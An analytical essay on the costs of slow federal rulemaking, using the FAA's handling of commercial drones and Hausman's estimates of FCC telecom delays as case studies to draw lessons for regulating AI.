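# The cost of slow rulemaking for fast-moving technologies: drones and the lessons for AI

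## How rules are made and how the cost of delay is measured

Rulemaking is the legal procedure by which a government agency writes binding rules under powers given by the legislature. In the United States it commonly takes years, and some technologies change a great deal in that time. Commercial drones are a well-documented case. Commercial drone flights were illegal in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, allowed them, so late rules kept companies from flying. Developers can train most artificial intelligence (AI) models without permission, so the worry with AI is that they can carry on while a rule is delayed. How much harm slow rulemaking does depends on what would have happened with a faster rule, which nobody can observe.

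### From mandate to court challenge

A rule usually starts when Congress passes a statute that requires an agency to regulate something but leaves the details open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), Congress delegates this work mainly because agencies have the technical expertise. But an agency doesn't always start work promptly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 such mandates to the FAA in *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001). It found that the FAA started work on about 60 percent of them within six months but took at least five years to start on a quarter.

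The agency then gathers evidence. It may convene an advisory committee of outside experts and affected companies, so that technical disputes are raised before lawyers draft the rule. The committee's work has no fixed length. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) describes two drinking-water rules that the Environmental Protection Agency based on the work of an expert panel from years earlier. Panels, public meetings, travel and analysis cost more than $13 million for the group of seven rules that included these two.

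The agency next drafts the proposed rule, giving its reasons and, for rules with an annual economic effect of roughly $100 million or more, an analysis of costs and benefits. If the draft is "significant", it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA checks the analysis, circulates the draft to other agencies and makes sure that it fits the President's policy. It has 90 days, with one possible extension of up to 30, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation* (2025). *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, puts the typical review at about two and a half months. Of the 12 rules that GAO followed through OIRA review in its 2009 report, 10 were changed, five of them in the binding text. The official review times probably understate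 the time involved, because only the formal review left data. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that OIRA often gets involved informally before then, and that agencies spend time preparing to defend themselves.

The agency then publishes the proposal and takes comments from anyone, for a period that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) gives as 30 to 60 days. Comments let people outside government correct the agency's facts, and the agency has to consider them and respond. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites research by Yackee and colleagues showing that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on the final text.

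After that the agency revises the rule, sends it through OIRA again and publishes the final version with its answers to the comments. A final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. For major rules the wait is 60 days, to give Congress time to review and possibly overturn them. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond its statute, violated the Constitution or skipped a required procedure. Litigation often adds a year or more of uncertainty. Courts can also order an agency to take an action it has unreasonably delayed.

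The fixed periods in rulemaking (two OIRA reviews of 90 days each, 60 days of comment, and 60 days before a major rule takes effect) total 300 days, but real rules take much longer. The 16 that GAO studied in 2009 averaged just over four years from initiation to final publication, and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. The transport rules among them averaged just over three years. GAO had earlier found that 29 significant FAA rules took a median of two and a half years, and that six of them took ten years or more. Most of the time therefore goes into things without a deadline: hard technical questions, changes in priorities after an accident or a new demand from Congress, and layers of internal review. Deadlines on their own have not helped much. In 1998 the FAA gave itself 450 days to get from initiation to a published proposal. It had met that pace in 47 percent of projects in the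 three years before the reform, but did so in only 19 percent in the three years after.

Some writers think the slowness is exaggerated. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 401 days from first notice to final rule, with 46 percent of rules done in under a year, and treats the very slow ones as outliers at particular agencies. Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Cato counts from the proposal, but in most of GAO's cases the agency had spent at least as long before the proposal as it would spend after it. A company that cannot operate without a rule starts waiting when its product is ready, which can be earlier still.

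Part of the delay is a choice about how much checking to do, and agencies can go faster by doing less. The law lets them skip the proposal and comment stage for "good cause", where following it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO counted 55 rules that agencies expedited in response to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of them. In an October 2025 memorandum, OIRA cut its own review to 28 days for most actions that loosen regulation, and to 14 days for repeals of rules that look unlawful on their face. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) notes that the memorandum also encourages agencies to drop public comment when they repeal rules they have concluded lack a legal basis.

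### Why regulators are late, and why being early is hard

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. A four-year rulemaking is tolerable when the technology changes little in that time, but otherwise the agency may finish a rule for products that nobody sells any more.

Speed alone wouldn't fix this, because a regulator who acts early knows little. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of this problem in 1980. Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then people have bought the product, companies have built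 plants and governments have come to depend on the jobs. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that society can easily correct, which meant keeping several technical options open, avoiding reliance on a few very large units of highly specialised equipment, and continuing to look for errors.

The dilemma is also milder for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. Engineers who had never seen a particular engine still knew what its exhaust would contain. Drones mostly fit this pattern, since their obvious dangers are hitting an aircraft and falling on someone. The article finds risk management harder for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general-purpose AI fairly well. Early rules for AI will therefore probably contain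 more mistakes than early rules for drones, which is a reason to make them easy to revise. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planned revision as the default for new technologies generally.

### Two defaults and one set of accounts

The effect of delaying a rule depends on the law that applies in the meantime. Some activities, such as commercial drone flights in the United States, are prohibited by default, which means they stay illegal until a rule or an individual permission allows them. Delay keeps the benefits of these activities from the public. Other activities, such as training most AI models, are permitted by default and stay legal until a rule restricts them, so delay leaves the public without the protection a rule would provide.

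Slow rulemaking delayed protection for American workers exposed to silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs. The rule took more than 19 years to finish, according to *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health news report on a study by the advocacy group of that name. Employers kept operating during that time, and workers kept breathing the dust. Similarly, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone regulated their exhaust.

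For an activity that is prohibited by default, the accounts of a delay come down to one line:

**Net cost of delay = benefits forgone − harm avoided − value of what is learned while waiting**

If the result is negative, the delay was worthwhile. For an activity that is permitted by default, the cost of delay is the harm that a timely rule would have prevented, minus both the benefits it would have suppressed and the value of what regulators learned in the meantime. Collingridge's point adds another cost, because the eventual rule becomes more expensive the longer a permitted technology spreads.

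Estimating each term requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Benefits forgone depend on how good and how expensive the product would have been in the years when it was illegal, not on today's version and price. Harm avoided consists of accidents that would have happened on flights that never took place, so a clean safety record under a ban is little evidence of how much harm the ban prevented. The value of learning depends on whether the later rule was better than the one the agency would have written sooner. Economists have formal models of the trade-off between acting sooner and learning more, but in practice someone has to judge from the early drafts whether the rule improved. A ban also cuts off one of the main sources of experience to learn from, which leaves trials and other countries.

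Rulemaking under any system requires some months of drafting and comment. Only the time beyond that counts as delay, and people disagree about how much time is necessary.

### Hausman's telephones

The best-known attempt to put numbers on the cost of delay is *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997). Jerry Hausman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied mobile phones and voice messaging run from the telephone exchange, both of which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, had delayed.

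Hausman's measure is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Someone who would pay $13 a month for voice messaging and gets it for $8 has a surplus of $5. A ban has the same effect as a price so high that nobody buys, so it eliminates the whole surplus. Hausman therefore argues that keeping a product off the market costs consumers far more than raising its price.

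To add up the surplus, he estimated a demand curve from voice messaging subscriptions and prices in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, allowing for income, population, differences between states and trends over time. Price and demand influence each other, so he used prices in other states to isolate the part of each price that came from costs. He estimated an elasticity of −1.61, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price cuts subscriptions by about 1.6 percent. From this he calculated a consumer value of $1.27 billion a year at 1994 levels.

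That figure depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices that nobody was ever charged. Hausman's main version keeps the elasticity constant however high the price goes, so demand never quite reaches zero. He checked it against a straight line, where demand reaches zero at about $13 a month, $5 above the actual average price. Multiplying half of that $5 by 12 months and by the 16 million subscribers in 1996 gives $480 million a year. For mobile phones, he used prices from the 30 largest city markets and again tried more than one shape.

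| Service | Assumption about demand at high prices | Consumer value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voice messaging | Straight line, no buyers above $13 a month | $0.48 billion |
| Voice messaging | Constant elasticity | $1.27 billion |
| Voice messaging | Constant elasticity, top price set at the roughly $25 cost of a second line | $2.1 billion |
| Mobile phones | Straight line, no buyers above $97 a month | $24.2 billion |
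| Mobile phones | Straight line, top price raised to $125 | $31.2 billion |
| Mobile phones | Constant elasticity, counting only gains since 1985 | $49.8 billion |

The constant-elasticity figures are also fragile because the surplus under such a curve is infinite when the elasticity is 1 or less. Hausman's margin of error for voice messaging (a standard error of 0.52) easily includes 1, and a simpler regression on the same data gave 0.82. For mobile phones he estimated 0.51, so he had to count only the gains since 1985.

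Hausman then applied these values to the years of delay. AT&T, the national telephone monopoly of the time, applied to offer voice messaging in 1981. The FCC refused to let it run the service as part of its ordinary network, and a court judgment then barred the local companies split off from AT&T from offering it. They launched it in 1990. In his introduction, Hausman puts the delay at roughly ten years, counting from the first proposals in the late 1970s, but in his detailed account he attributes five to seven years to the FCC and the court. He estimates that consumers lost about $1.1 billion in 1988 alone, even if the price would have been 50 percent higher that year.

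Mobile phones were technically ready in the early 1970s but did not reach American customers until 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether AT&T, its rivals or both should run them. Hausman estimates the loss in 1983 at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars, assuming a price 50 percent above the 1994 level, or $16.7 billion if demand is also halved. He puts the total for the whole delay at close to $100 billion but doesn't show the calculation. Ten years at even the lower annual figure would be $167 billion, so he must have assumed much smaller losses in the early years.

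Two economists published comments alongside the paper. Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist of the FCC, criticized the price it assumed for an earlier launch. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a 50 percent mark-up looks far too small. Spread over three years, as Hausman spreads handset prices, $2,600 is $72 a month before call charges, compared with an average service bill of $49 in 1996. The market of the 1970s would surely have been small at first. This seems the most damaging objection to the $100 billion estimate.

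Rosston also found that the delay allowed some useful learning. The FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the mobile spectrum to a single operator, but by 1981 it had settled on two per city. An earlier launch might have meant a monopoly, so part of the delay helped bring about competition. Hausman assigns no value to that competition, but his argument that high prices hurt consumers less than having no service would also apply to a monopoly.

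On harm avoided, Hausman does offer a number for voice messaging. The FCC had worried that AT&T would load the costs of the new service onto captive local customers. He puts the possible welfare loss at under $100,000 a year, against more than $1 billion in benefits. Rosston replied that this kind of calculation leaves out large transfers of money from customers to companies, and the damage if an incumbent uses its local network against competitors. He suggested too that the FCC may have withheld permission as a bargaining chip to make the companies open their networks. Hausman's answer was that consumers were the pawns in that game. (He had himself testified for the local telephone companies in a separate FCC case about pricing.)

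The other commentator, Ariel Pakes, found the statistics weak. He objected that the calculation depends on prices outside the range of the data, and that the model leaves out answering machines, the obvious substitute for voice messaging. He also complained that the paper does not examine whether the delay had benefits. Yet he accepted the rough size of the lower estimates because their implications were plausible, such as a keen business user valuing a mobile phone at $100 a month. He even thought $1 billion for voice messaging was implausibly low. The estimates omit lost profits and inventions that companies never attempted because they expected delays.

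The cost of delay is still large for both services, but the mobile total is much less certain than the voice messaging figure. Pakes also noted that Hausman's method needs sales data, so it can estimate the cost of a delay only after the delay is over. The drone industry estimated what waiting cost it before there was much of a market to observe, so its estimate was not based on such data.

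## The American ban on commercial drones and its first exemptions

The FAA banned commercial drone flights through a policy notice rather than a rule that had gone through public comment. *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) stated that nobody could fly a drone in American airspace without specific authority. Public bodies such as the military could apply for a certificate. Hobbyists could rely on safety guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for drones, which did not allow flights for payment, and had issued five. A company therefore could not photograph a field for a farmer with the same drone a hobbyist could use to photograph it for fun.

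The FAA's stated concern was that drones would interfere with other aircraft or endanger people on the ground. Pilots wanted the agency to be strict. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association warned its members of a potential "three-dimensional minefield" in *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). But the FAA also announced in its notice that it would study a more lightly regulated category for small, slow drones that stayed within the operator's sight and might not need an airworthiness certificate. The rule it adopted nine years later was close to this.

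### The Pirker case

The FAA's power to make commercial flights illegal through a policy notice was doubtful. The case that might have settled this began in October 2011, when Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a drone around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video. The FAA fined him $10,000. It alleged that he was paid for the flight and that he flew the drone through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. The agency charged him under an older rule against operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly, not under the 2007 policy. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it argued that this rule was binding even if the policy notice was not.

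An administrative law judge threw out the fine in March 2014, reasoning that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as something other than "aircraft", since otherwise its rules would cover paper planes. Vision Systems Design's *UAV roundup 1/30* gives another reason for the decision, that the FAA had never given the public notice needed to make its policy law. In November the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the decision. The board held in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that any device used for flight is an aircraft, so the rule against reckless flying applied to Pirker's drone. It declined to rule on anything else, which left the legal force of the commercial ban undecided. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting guilt, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

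Many people obeyed the ban anyway, or at least worried about it. The FAA regularly sent cease-and-desist letters to operators whose flights it considered commercial or dangerous. DroneLife describes one vague letter that disrupted a drone journalism course. The instructor, Pham, had chosen environmental and farming stories so his students would not have to fly over cities. One student had flown along the Missouri River and collected evidence that oil and gas companies were taking water for drilling without paying the government.

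### Exemptions under Section 333

In February 2012 President Obama signed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which required the FAA to integrate civil drones into American airspace by September 30, 2015. The FAA expected to propose rules later in 2012 (Werfelman, 2012, *Joining In*), but it did not propose them until February 2015.

Section 333 of the Act let the FAA decide, before any general rule existed, that particular drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate. The FAA received the first petition for an exemption in January 2014 and granted the first exemptions that September.

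The company that wanted to fly a drone, not the drone's manufacturer, had to petition the FAA for an exemption. It named its drone models and intended uses, listed the regulations it wanted relief from, and explained why the exemption would not reduce safety. Shermon and Moeen (2019), in *Zooming In or Zooming Out*, used these files to study drone manufacturers. They note that each new petitioner had to apply even if the FAA had already approved the same model for somebody else. In their sample, 57 percent of models received more than one exemption, and those models averaged 50 exemptions each, so the FAA was reviewing much the same request many times.

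Early reviews took as long as 215 days, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). As petitions piled up, the FAA changed its method in spring 2015. Contractors checked each petition against a checklist. If it closely resembled one the FAA had already granted, it qualified for a "summary grant" based on a template, with a final review by FAA staff. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March 2015 to 314 in May. The FAA then met its 120-day target until applications surged again. By the end of the programme in August 2016, the FAA had granted 5,543 exemptions and 863 amendments.

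The template covered daytime flights below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight, and away from people and airports. Once these conditions suited most applicants, the FAA was in effect issuing a general rule to one company at a time.

The FAA did little to check that operators followed the conditions of their exemptions. The Inspector General found that it relied on what applicants wrote and did not verify, before or after approval, that they met the conditions (such as holding a pilot certificate) or understood them. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although his exemption required him to stay five nautical miles away unless he had a formal agreement. He told the FAA that he had not read and understood the exemption. Another violated the exemption by flying at night, and the required monthly activity reports showed this. Those reports went to a different office from the one responsible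 for inspections, and nobody acted on them for four months, until a complaint led an inspector to ask for them. The FAA also often did not know where to find operators. It tracked them only by mailing address, which could be a lawyer's, and one operator flew at 12 locations in six states within a month.

These examples do not show how common violations were, because the auditors visited only 4 of the FAA's 77 district offices and picked ones with a lot of drone activity. The FAA accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations and said it had already carried out four of them, partly through guidance and training that came with Part 107. The Inspector General asked for more evidence before closing those four.

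The audit still weakens the idea that individual review made flying much safer. Companies waited months for a standard set of conditions that nobody checked, and the FAA could have imposed them by rule. The paperwork may have deterred some careless operators, but presumably some careful ones too.

### Part 107 and how late it was

The FAA released Part 107 in June 2016, and it took effect on August 29. Companies no longer needed individual permission for routine flights. A pilot who had passed a knowledge test could fly a drone under 55 pounds for business. The survey *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) lists the main operating limits. Pilots had to keep the drone in sight, fly no faster than 100 miles an hour, and stay below 400 feet unless they were close to a structure. They could fly only in daylight, or in twilight with anti-collision lights. They needed a waiver to go beyond these limits,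 for example to fly at night. FAA officials told the Inspector General that the rule was generally more permissive than the exemptions had been.

How late the rule was depends on the starting point. The FAA took 16 months to get from proposal to final rule, only a little longer than the median that Cato reports for federal rules. But it had been working on the rules since 2009, according to AVweb's *UAS Advocates Press FAA; Drone Ditches In Pacific*, so the whole process took about seven years, compared with an average of four in GAO's sample. Hagemann (2016), in *FAA Drone Rules Could Kill Innovation*, counts from Congress's deadline and finds the rule almost nine months late. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, quoted an FAA official as telling the industry that routine flights would not come before 2011. Measured against that date, the rule was about five years late, although the official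 was talking about broader access to the airspace than Part 107 gave.

### The $27 million a day

The best-known figure for the cost of waiting was $27 million a day in lost economic impact. It came from Michael Toscano, president of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's trade group. His source was *The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* (2013), a forecast that AUVSI commissioned from the airline analyst Darryl Jenkins and the economist Bijan Vasigh. The forecast put the cost of delay at more than $10 billion a year, or $27.6 million a day.

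They estimated an impact of $2.28 billion for 2015, the first year of legal flights. They assumed it would double in the second year, grow by half in the third and increase by 5 percent a year after that. Applying these rates reproduces their totals and explains the daily figure.

| Year | Growth assumed | Impact in that year | Impact per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First year | $2.28 billion | $6.2 million |
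| 2016 | Doubles | $4.55 billion | $12.5 million |
| 2017 | Up 50 percent | $6.83 billion | $18.7 million |
| 2020 | Up 5 percent a year | $7.90 billion | $21.7 million |
| 2025 | Up 5 percent a year | $10.09 billion | $27.6 million |

The $27.6 million a day is the forecast for 2025, and the figure for the first year, 2015, is less than a quarter of it. Using the 2025 figure is defensible if a year's delay pushes the whole path back by a year, because the total up to 2025 then loses its final and largest year. But most of that loss comes long after the delay, and only if the industry never catches up. Companies that started later would have had better and cheaper drones, so they would probably have grown faster. The 334 days between Congress's deadline and the day Part 107 took effect come to $9.2 billion at the 2025 rate and $2.1 billion at the 2015 rate. Even the lower figure ignores the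 flights that exemptions already allowed.

The forecast also depends heavily on farming, which accounts for 92 percent of the 2015 impact. Jenkins and Vasigh interviewed 30 industry experts by telephone, and their answers suggested that about 150,000 farm drones would be sold a year once the market matured. Scaling Japanese sales up to the area of American farmland gave 165,000. Jenkins and Vasigh used a figure of 100,000, which they called conservative. They also assumed that Americans would adopt drones as the Japanese had, that buyers could get finance and insurance, and that drones would cause no net loss of jobs.

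"Economic impact" is a different measure from the consumer surplus that Hausman estimated for telephones. Jenkins and Vasigh started with the wages, parts and taxes involved in making drones, about $1.15 billion in 2015, and roughly doubled this to allow for spending by suppliers and workers. Much of that is the cost of producing drones, and without a drone industry many of the workers would have been making something else. Farmers' gains are closer to what an economist would want to count, but they left out savings on pesticides and subtracted nothing for accidents. Their total could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of the benefits forgone.

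Farm drones did not spread as the forecast required. CleanTechnica's *America's Drone Ban Hands Productivity Gains to the Rest of the World* (2025), an opinion article, describes limited American uptake compared with China's. Drones in general did much better. FAA figures in *Infrastructural Requirements and Regulatory Challenges of a Sustainable Urban Air Mobility Ecosystem* (2023), apparently for the end of 2020, show over 203,000 certified remote pilots and 1.7 million drones. Those totals do not separate out farm drones or give a dollar value, so they cannot test the forecast directly. Part 107's remaining limits may also have held farmers back, so low uptake does not prove that they did not want drones.

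Like AUVSI, the FAA was guessing. The Mercatus Center's *FAA Projections Reflect Deep Uncertainty about the Effect of Regulations* compares two forecasts that the FAA published together in 2016. One was for 2.7 million commercial drones sold by 2020, and the other was for a commercial fleet of about 542,500 that year.

### Whether the delay suppressed innovation

The backlog of petitions is the most direct evidence that the ban held companies back. The growth in pilots is further evidence. The FAA granted 5,543 exemptions in two years, and a little over four years after Part 107 there were more than 203,000 certified pilots. This comparison exaggerates the rule's effect, because one exemption could cover several pilots, some of the new pilots had presumably been flying illegally, and drones kept improving. Still, the gap seems too large for those reasons to explain all of it.

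Some companies took their work abroad. In *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a comment on the proposed rule for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Dourado, Hagemann and Thierer told the FAA that many of the most innovative advances were already happening in other countries. *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020) credits Canada's earlier rules with giving its drone companies a head start of several years, but cites only a news report as support. The paper also says that crop monitoring by drone had become common in both Canada and the United States by 2020, so the Americans seem to have caught up in that use within about four years. Innovation that moves abroad is also a smaller loss than innovation that never happens, because American customers can buy the results later.

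Shermon and Moeen's dataset cannot show whether companies entered the market faster after Part 107 began, because it stops at that point and covers only manufacturers whose drones flew under exemptions between 2014 and 2016. It does show that manufacturers entered while every customer still needed individual permission. Shermon and Moeen attribute the industry's takeoff partly to small, cheap components developed for smartphones and to open-source designs, and partly to growing social and legal acceptance. Because these changes came at about the same time, it is hard to say what the law contributed. Investors didn't wait for a rule either. Even Ravich, a strong critic of the FAA, describes investment in civil drones as vigorous from about 2006 in *Grounding Innovation* (2018).

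Venture funding for drone startups fell in the quarter when Part 107 took effect. Khoury, in *Venture Capital for Drone Startups Has Plummeted*, reports that investors put $106 million into 13 deals in the second quarter of 2016 and $55 million into 8 deals in the third. We can infer very little from the fall about what an earlier rule would have done, although one would expect funding to rise if the missing rule had been the main thing holding investors back. With so few deals, a couple of large ones could account for the difference. Funding was also already in decline, down 59 percent since the previous year. Khoury reports that analysts thought a few companies had won the contest to build the hardware, so money was moving to software, and adds that the rule still prevented most deliveries. Investors had also known the outline of the rule since February 2015 and could have acted on it then.

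No study seems to identify the causal effect of the delay on innovation. Virginia Herbst, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, asked a closely related question, how regulatory uncertainty affects innovation by established companies and startups in the American drone industry. But a company can suffer from uncertainty about future rules or from a ban that lasts too long, either without the other. A causal study would need to compare similar companies that got permission at different times. The sudden rise in approvals in spring 2015 might make this possible, because companies that applied a few months apart faced very different waits.

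### Permission first or punishment afterwards

Ravich argues that the FAA should have allowed commercial drones in general and dealt with careless or malicious operators case by case. He thinks that those who want to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof, and that the FAA acted on fears rather than data. He adds that the missed deadline rewarded unscrupulous companies, which took the business while conscientious ones waited. Ravich has an interest here, as he was general counsel of PrecisionHawk, a farm-drone company, when it won one of the first authorizations. Dourado and colleagues similarly complain that the FAA described the risks of carrying loads, flying over people and flying beyond the pilot's sight without considering the benefits. They would rely on lawsuits for negligence or defective design instead of prohibitions.

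A ban can also make people less safe. Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways from the Latest Major Study on Regulating Drones* gives the example of using a drone instead of a person to inspect a tower or bridge. If the FAA forbids the flight, a worker may have to climb the structure instead.

The main weakness of punishing operators afterwards is that the authorities have to find them. The Inspector General reported that the FAA often could not do so, and that its radar could not detect small drones. By April 2016 the agency had opened 30 enforcement actions and collected $22,805 in penalties. The Pirker case took more than three years from the flight to a settlement of $1,100, which is unlikely to deter many people. The FAA introduced compulsory registration in December 2015, but this probably helps mostly when somebody recovers the drone. Lawsuits are also limited, because the owner of a $1,000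 drone could never pay for the loss of an airliner. In 2016 the FAA still did not know what would happen if a jet engine sucked in a small drone. Michael Huerta, then its head, defended the agency's "careful and deliberate approach".

These are good reasons to keep drones low and away from airports, but they don't explain why a rule allowing flights within the pilot's sight took until 2016. The FAA had described that category in 2007, and from 2014 it let thousands of companies make such flights without checking the companies first. It could probably have adopted something like Part 107 several years earlier with little extra risk. The case for caution is stronger for flights beyond the pilot's sight, because the pilot cannot see an approaching aircraft and avoid it. Part 107 kept those flights illegal unless the FAA granted a waiver.

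## Waivers and pilot programmes for longer drone flights

A Part 107 waiver lets one operator depart from a stated limit in the rule after showing the FAA that the flight will still be safe. Companies particularly wanted waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning farther than the pilot can see the drone with the naked eye. Inspecting a long pipeline or delivering a parcel across a town is hardly practical without such flights. The FAA also ran pilot programmes in which selected governments and companies tested BVLOS flights, partly to gather evidence for a general rule.

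### What an applicant has to show

According to GAO's *Drones* (2023), a waiver application describes the flight, its location, its limits and the crew's procedures, and analyses the hazards and how the operator will reduce them. For a flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the hard part is explaining how the drone will stay clear of other aircraft. The operator can post visual observers along the route to watch for aircraft, or use a receiver for ADS-B, the signal with which many crewed aircraft broadcast their position. Most approved BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), although the FAA has also approved cameras, microphones and ground radar. ADS-B receivers can't detect aircraft that don't broadcast, such as gliders and some crop dusters.

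The FAA's Flight Standards Service reviews Part 107 waivers, with other offices joining in on some of them. The applicant proposes a safety measure, and the FAA decides whether it is good enough. In its guidance, the FAA asked for procedures to avoid collisions but gave no examples of procedures it would accept. One company told GAO that this trial and error made it hard to justify further spending on drones. Officials answered that the industry had not yet agreed on standards for technology that detects other aircraft, and that the law limits how far they can standardize waivers, which are meant to be exceptions. The legal argument is not very convincing, since the FAA had already used a template to issue many Section 333 exemptions.

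Ten of the 15 industry representatives whom GAO interviewed had received conflicting information from different FAA offices. One company got a waiver to fly a large drone BVLOS and later learned that it could no longer use that drone for the job. The FAA told the company to reapply by another route, then a day later told it not to because a different office would refuse the application. The drone had been on the ground for several months when GAO spoke to the company. GAO picked its interviewees partly because they had taken part in FAA programmes and committees, so they do not represent all applicants. But FAA officials acknowledged that the process was complex and hard to follow.

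### Refusals and waiting times

The FAA has refused most requests from the start. The Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) found that the FAA refused 73 percent of requests for operational waivers, which companies need to fly drones over people or beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. For fiscal years 2019 to 2021, GAO counted 17,098 Part 107 requests, of which the FAA approved about 20 percent and refused 63 percent. Nearly all the rest were withdrawn or cancelled. Of the requests that were not withdrawn or cancelled, the FAA refused 75 percent, so an applicant's chances had apparently not improved.

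The trade group AUVSI estimates that the FAA approved only 9 percent of waiver requests in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024, according to its president in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. The 2023 rate was probably low because the mix of requests had changed. Most early waivers were for night flights, which were relatively easy to approve, but a 2021 rule made most of those waivers unnecessary.

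A high refusal rate does not prove that the FAA was too strict, since officials told GAO that most refusals were due to incomplete applications. Evans's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI* cites FAA data showing that many applications are two sentences or less. However, the Inspector General found that the FAA explained its refusals poorly, so rejected applicants might not learn how to improve. The FAA has since added a video and a list of guiding questions to its website, but GAO's follow-up found that as of August 2025 it still had not explained to applicants how its offices review requests.

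Less is known about waiting times. In 2018 the FAA asked operators to apply 90 days ahead, though Aviation Today (2018) reported that most reviews were shorter. Since then, waits have fallen most clearly for police and fire departments, which can get a separate waiver from the general operating rules for aircraft (Part 91). Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* reports that a simpler process cut some waits from as much as several months to a few weeks. *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Overhaul*, by the drone manufacturer Skydio, gives an average wait for about a dozen agencies of 78 days before the change and about 30 days after it. There seems to be no published series showing whether companies' waits also fell.

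The FAA reports in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) that it has started using AI to process Part 107 waivers faster. Evans thinks this could make reviews more consistent, but worries that a system trained on past decisions would favour applications that resemble earlier approvals. That would be a particular problem for waivers, since new kinds of flight need them most.

### The Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND

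The Integration Pilot Program began with a presidential memorandum in October 2017. The FAA signed agreements with ten state, local and tribal governments, which brought in drone companies and worked with the agency to speed up approvals. One of them, a mosquito control district in Florida, withdrew for lack of money. The other nine and their partners made more than 21,000 flights before the programme ended in October 2020.

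The Inspector General's 2022 audit found that the programme had made some progress but that its results fell short of what companies and participants had expected. It attributed this to weak planning, problems with data requirements, staff turnover and poor coordination between FAA offices. The FAA also took more than a year to publish its final report on the programme. The committee advising the agency on a BVLOS rule said it never received that report and so could not use its lessons.

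The successor programme, BEYOND, started in October 2020 with eight of the nine remaining governments. It focused on BVLOS flights and aimed to move them from waivers to general rules. The Inspector General published an audit of it in June 2025. McNabb (2025) reports in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* that the participants met only one of the programme's six operational targets. One target was to make eight BVLOS flights in a month without a visual observer, and more in later months. Three of the eight participants partly met it, and only one reached operations without observers that the auditors considered scalable.

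Half of the eight participants said the targets did not suit their goals. All eight complained that drones lacked the traffic-management systems they would need in shared airspace. All but one had their FAA programme manager replaced. Two participants accounted for 95 percent of the 44,000 BVLOS flights, leaving about 2,200 for the other six. BEYOND therefore produced much less varied experience than you would expect from its flight total.

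### What the flight figures measure

The most encouraging figure in the 2025 audit is the rise in approvals for drone operations beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These approvals came by several routes, including waivers, exemptions and air carrier certificates. The FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers under Part 107 by October 2024, to 134 operators, but a single waiver can cover many flights.

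The FAA forecast more than a million such approvals by 2027, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The FAA grants waivers by the hundred and could hardly issue a million separate permits, so the figure probably counts individual flights or something close to them. It shows that activity grew about 22-fold, but it doesn't show that thousands of companies gained permission.

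| What was counted | Number | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVLOS waivers | 23 | First two years of Part 107 | Unmanned Airspace |
| BVLOS waivers under Part 107 | 190 | Up to October 2024 | McNabb |
| BVLOS waivers under Part 107 | 203 | 2024 only | Inside Unmanned Systems |
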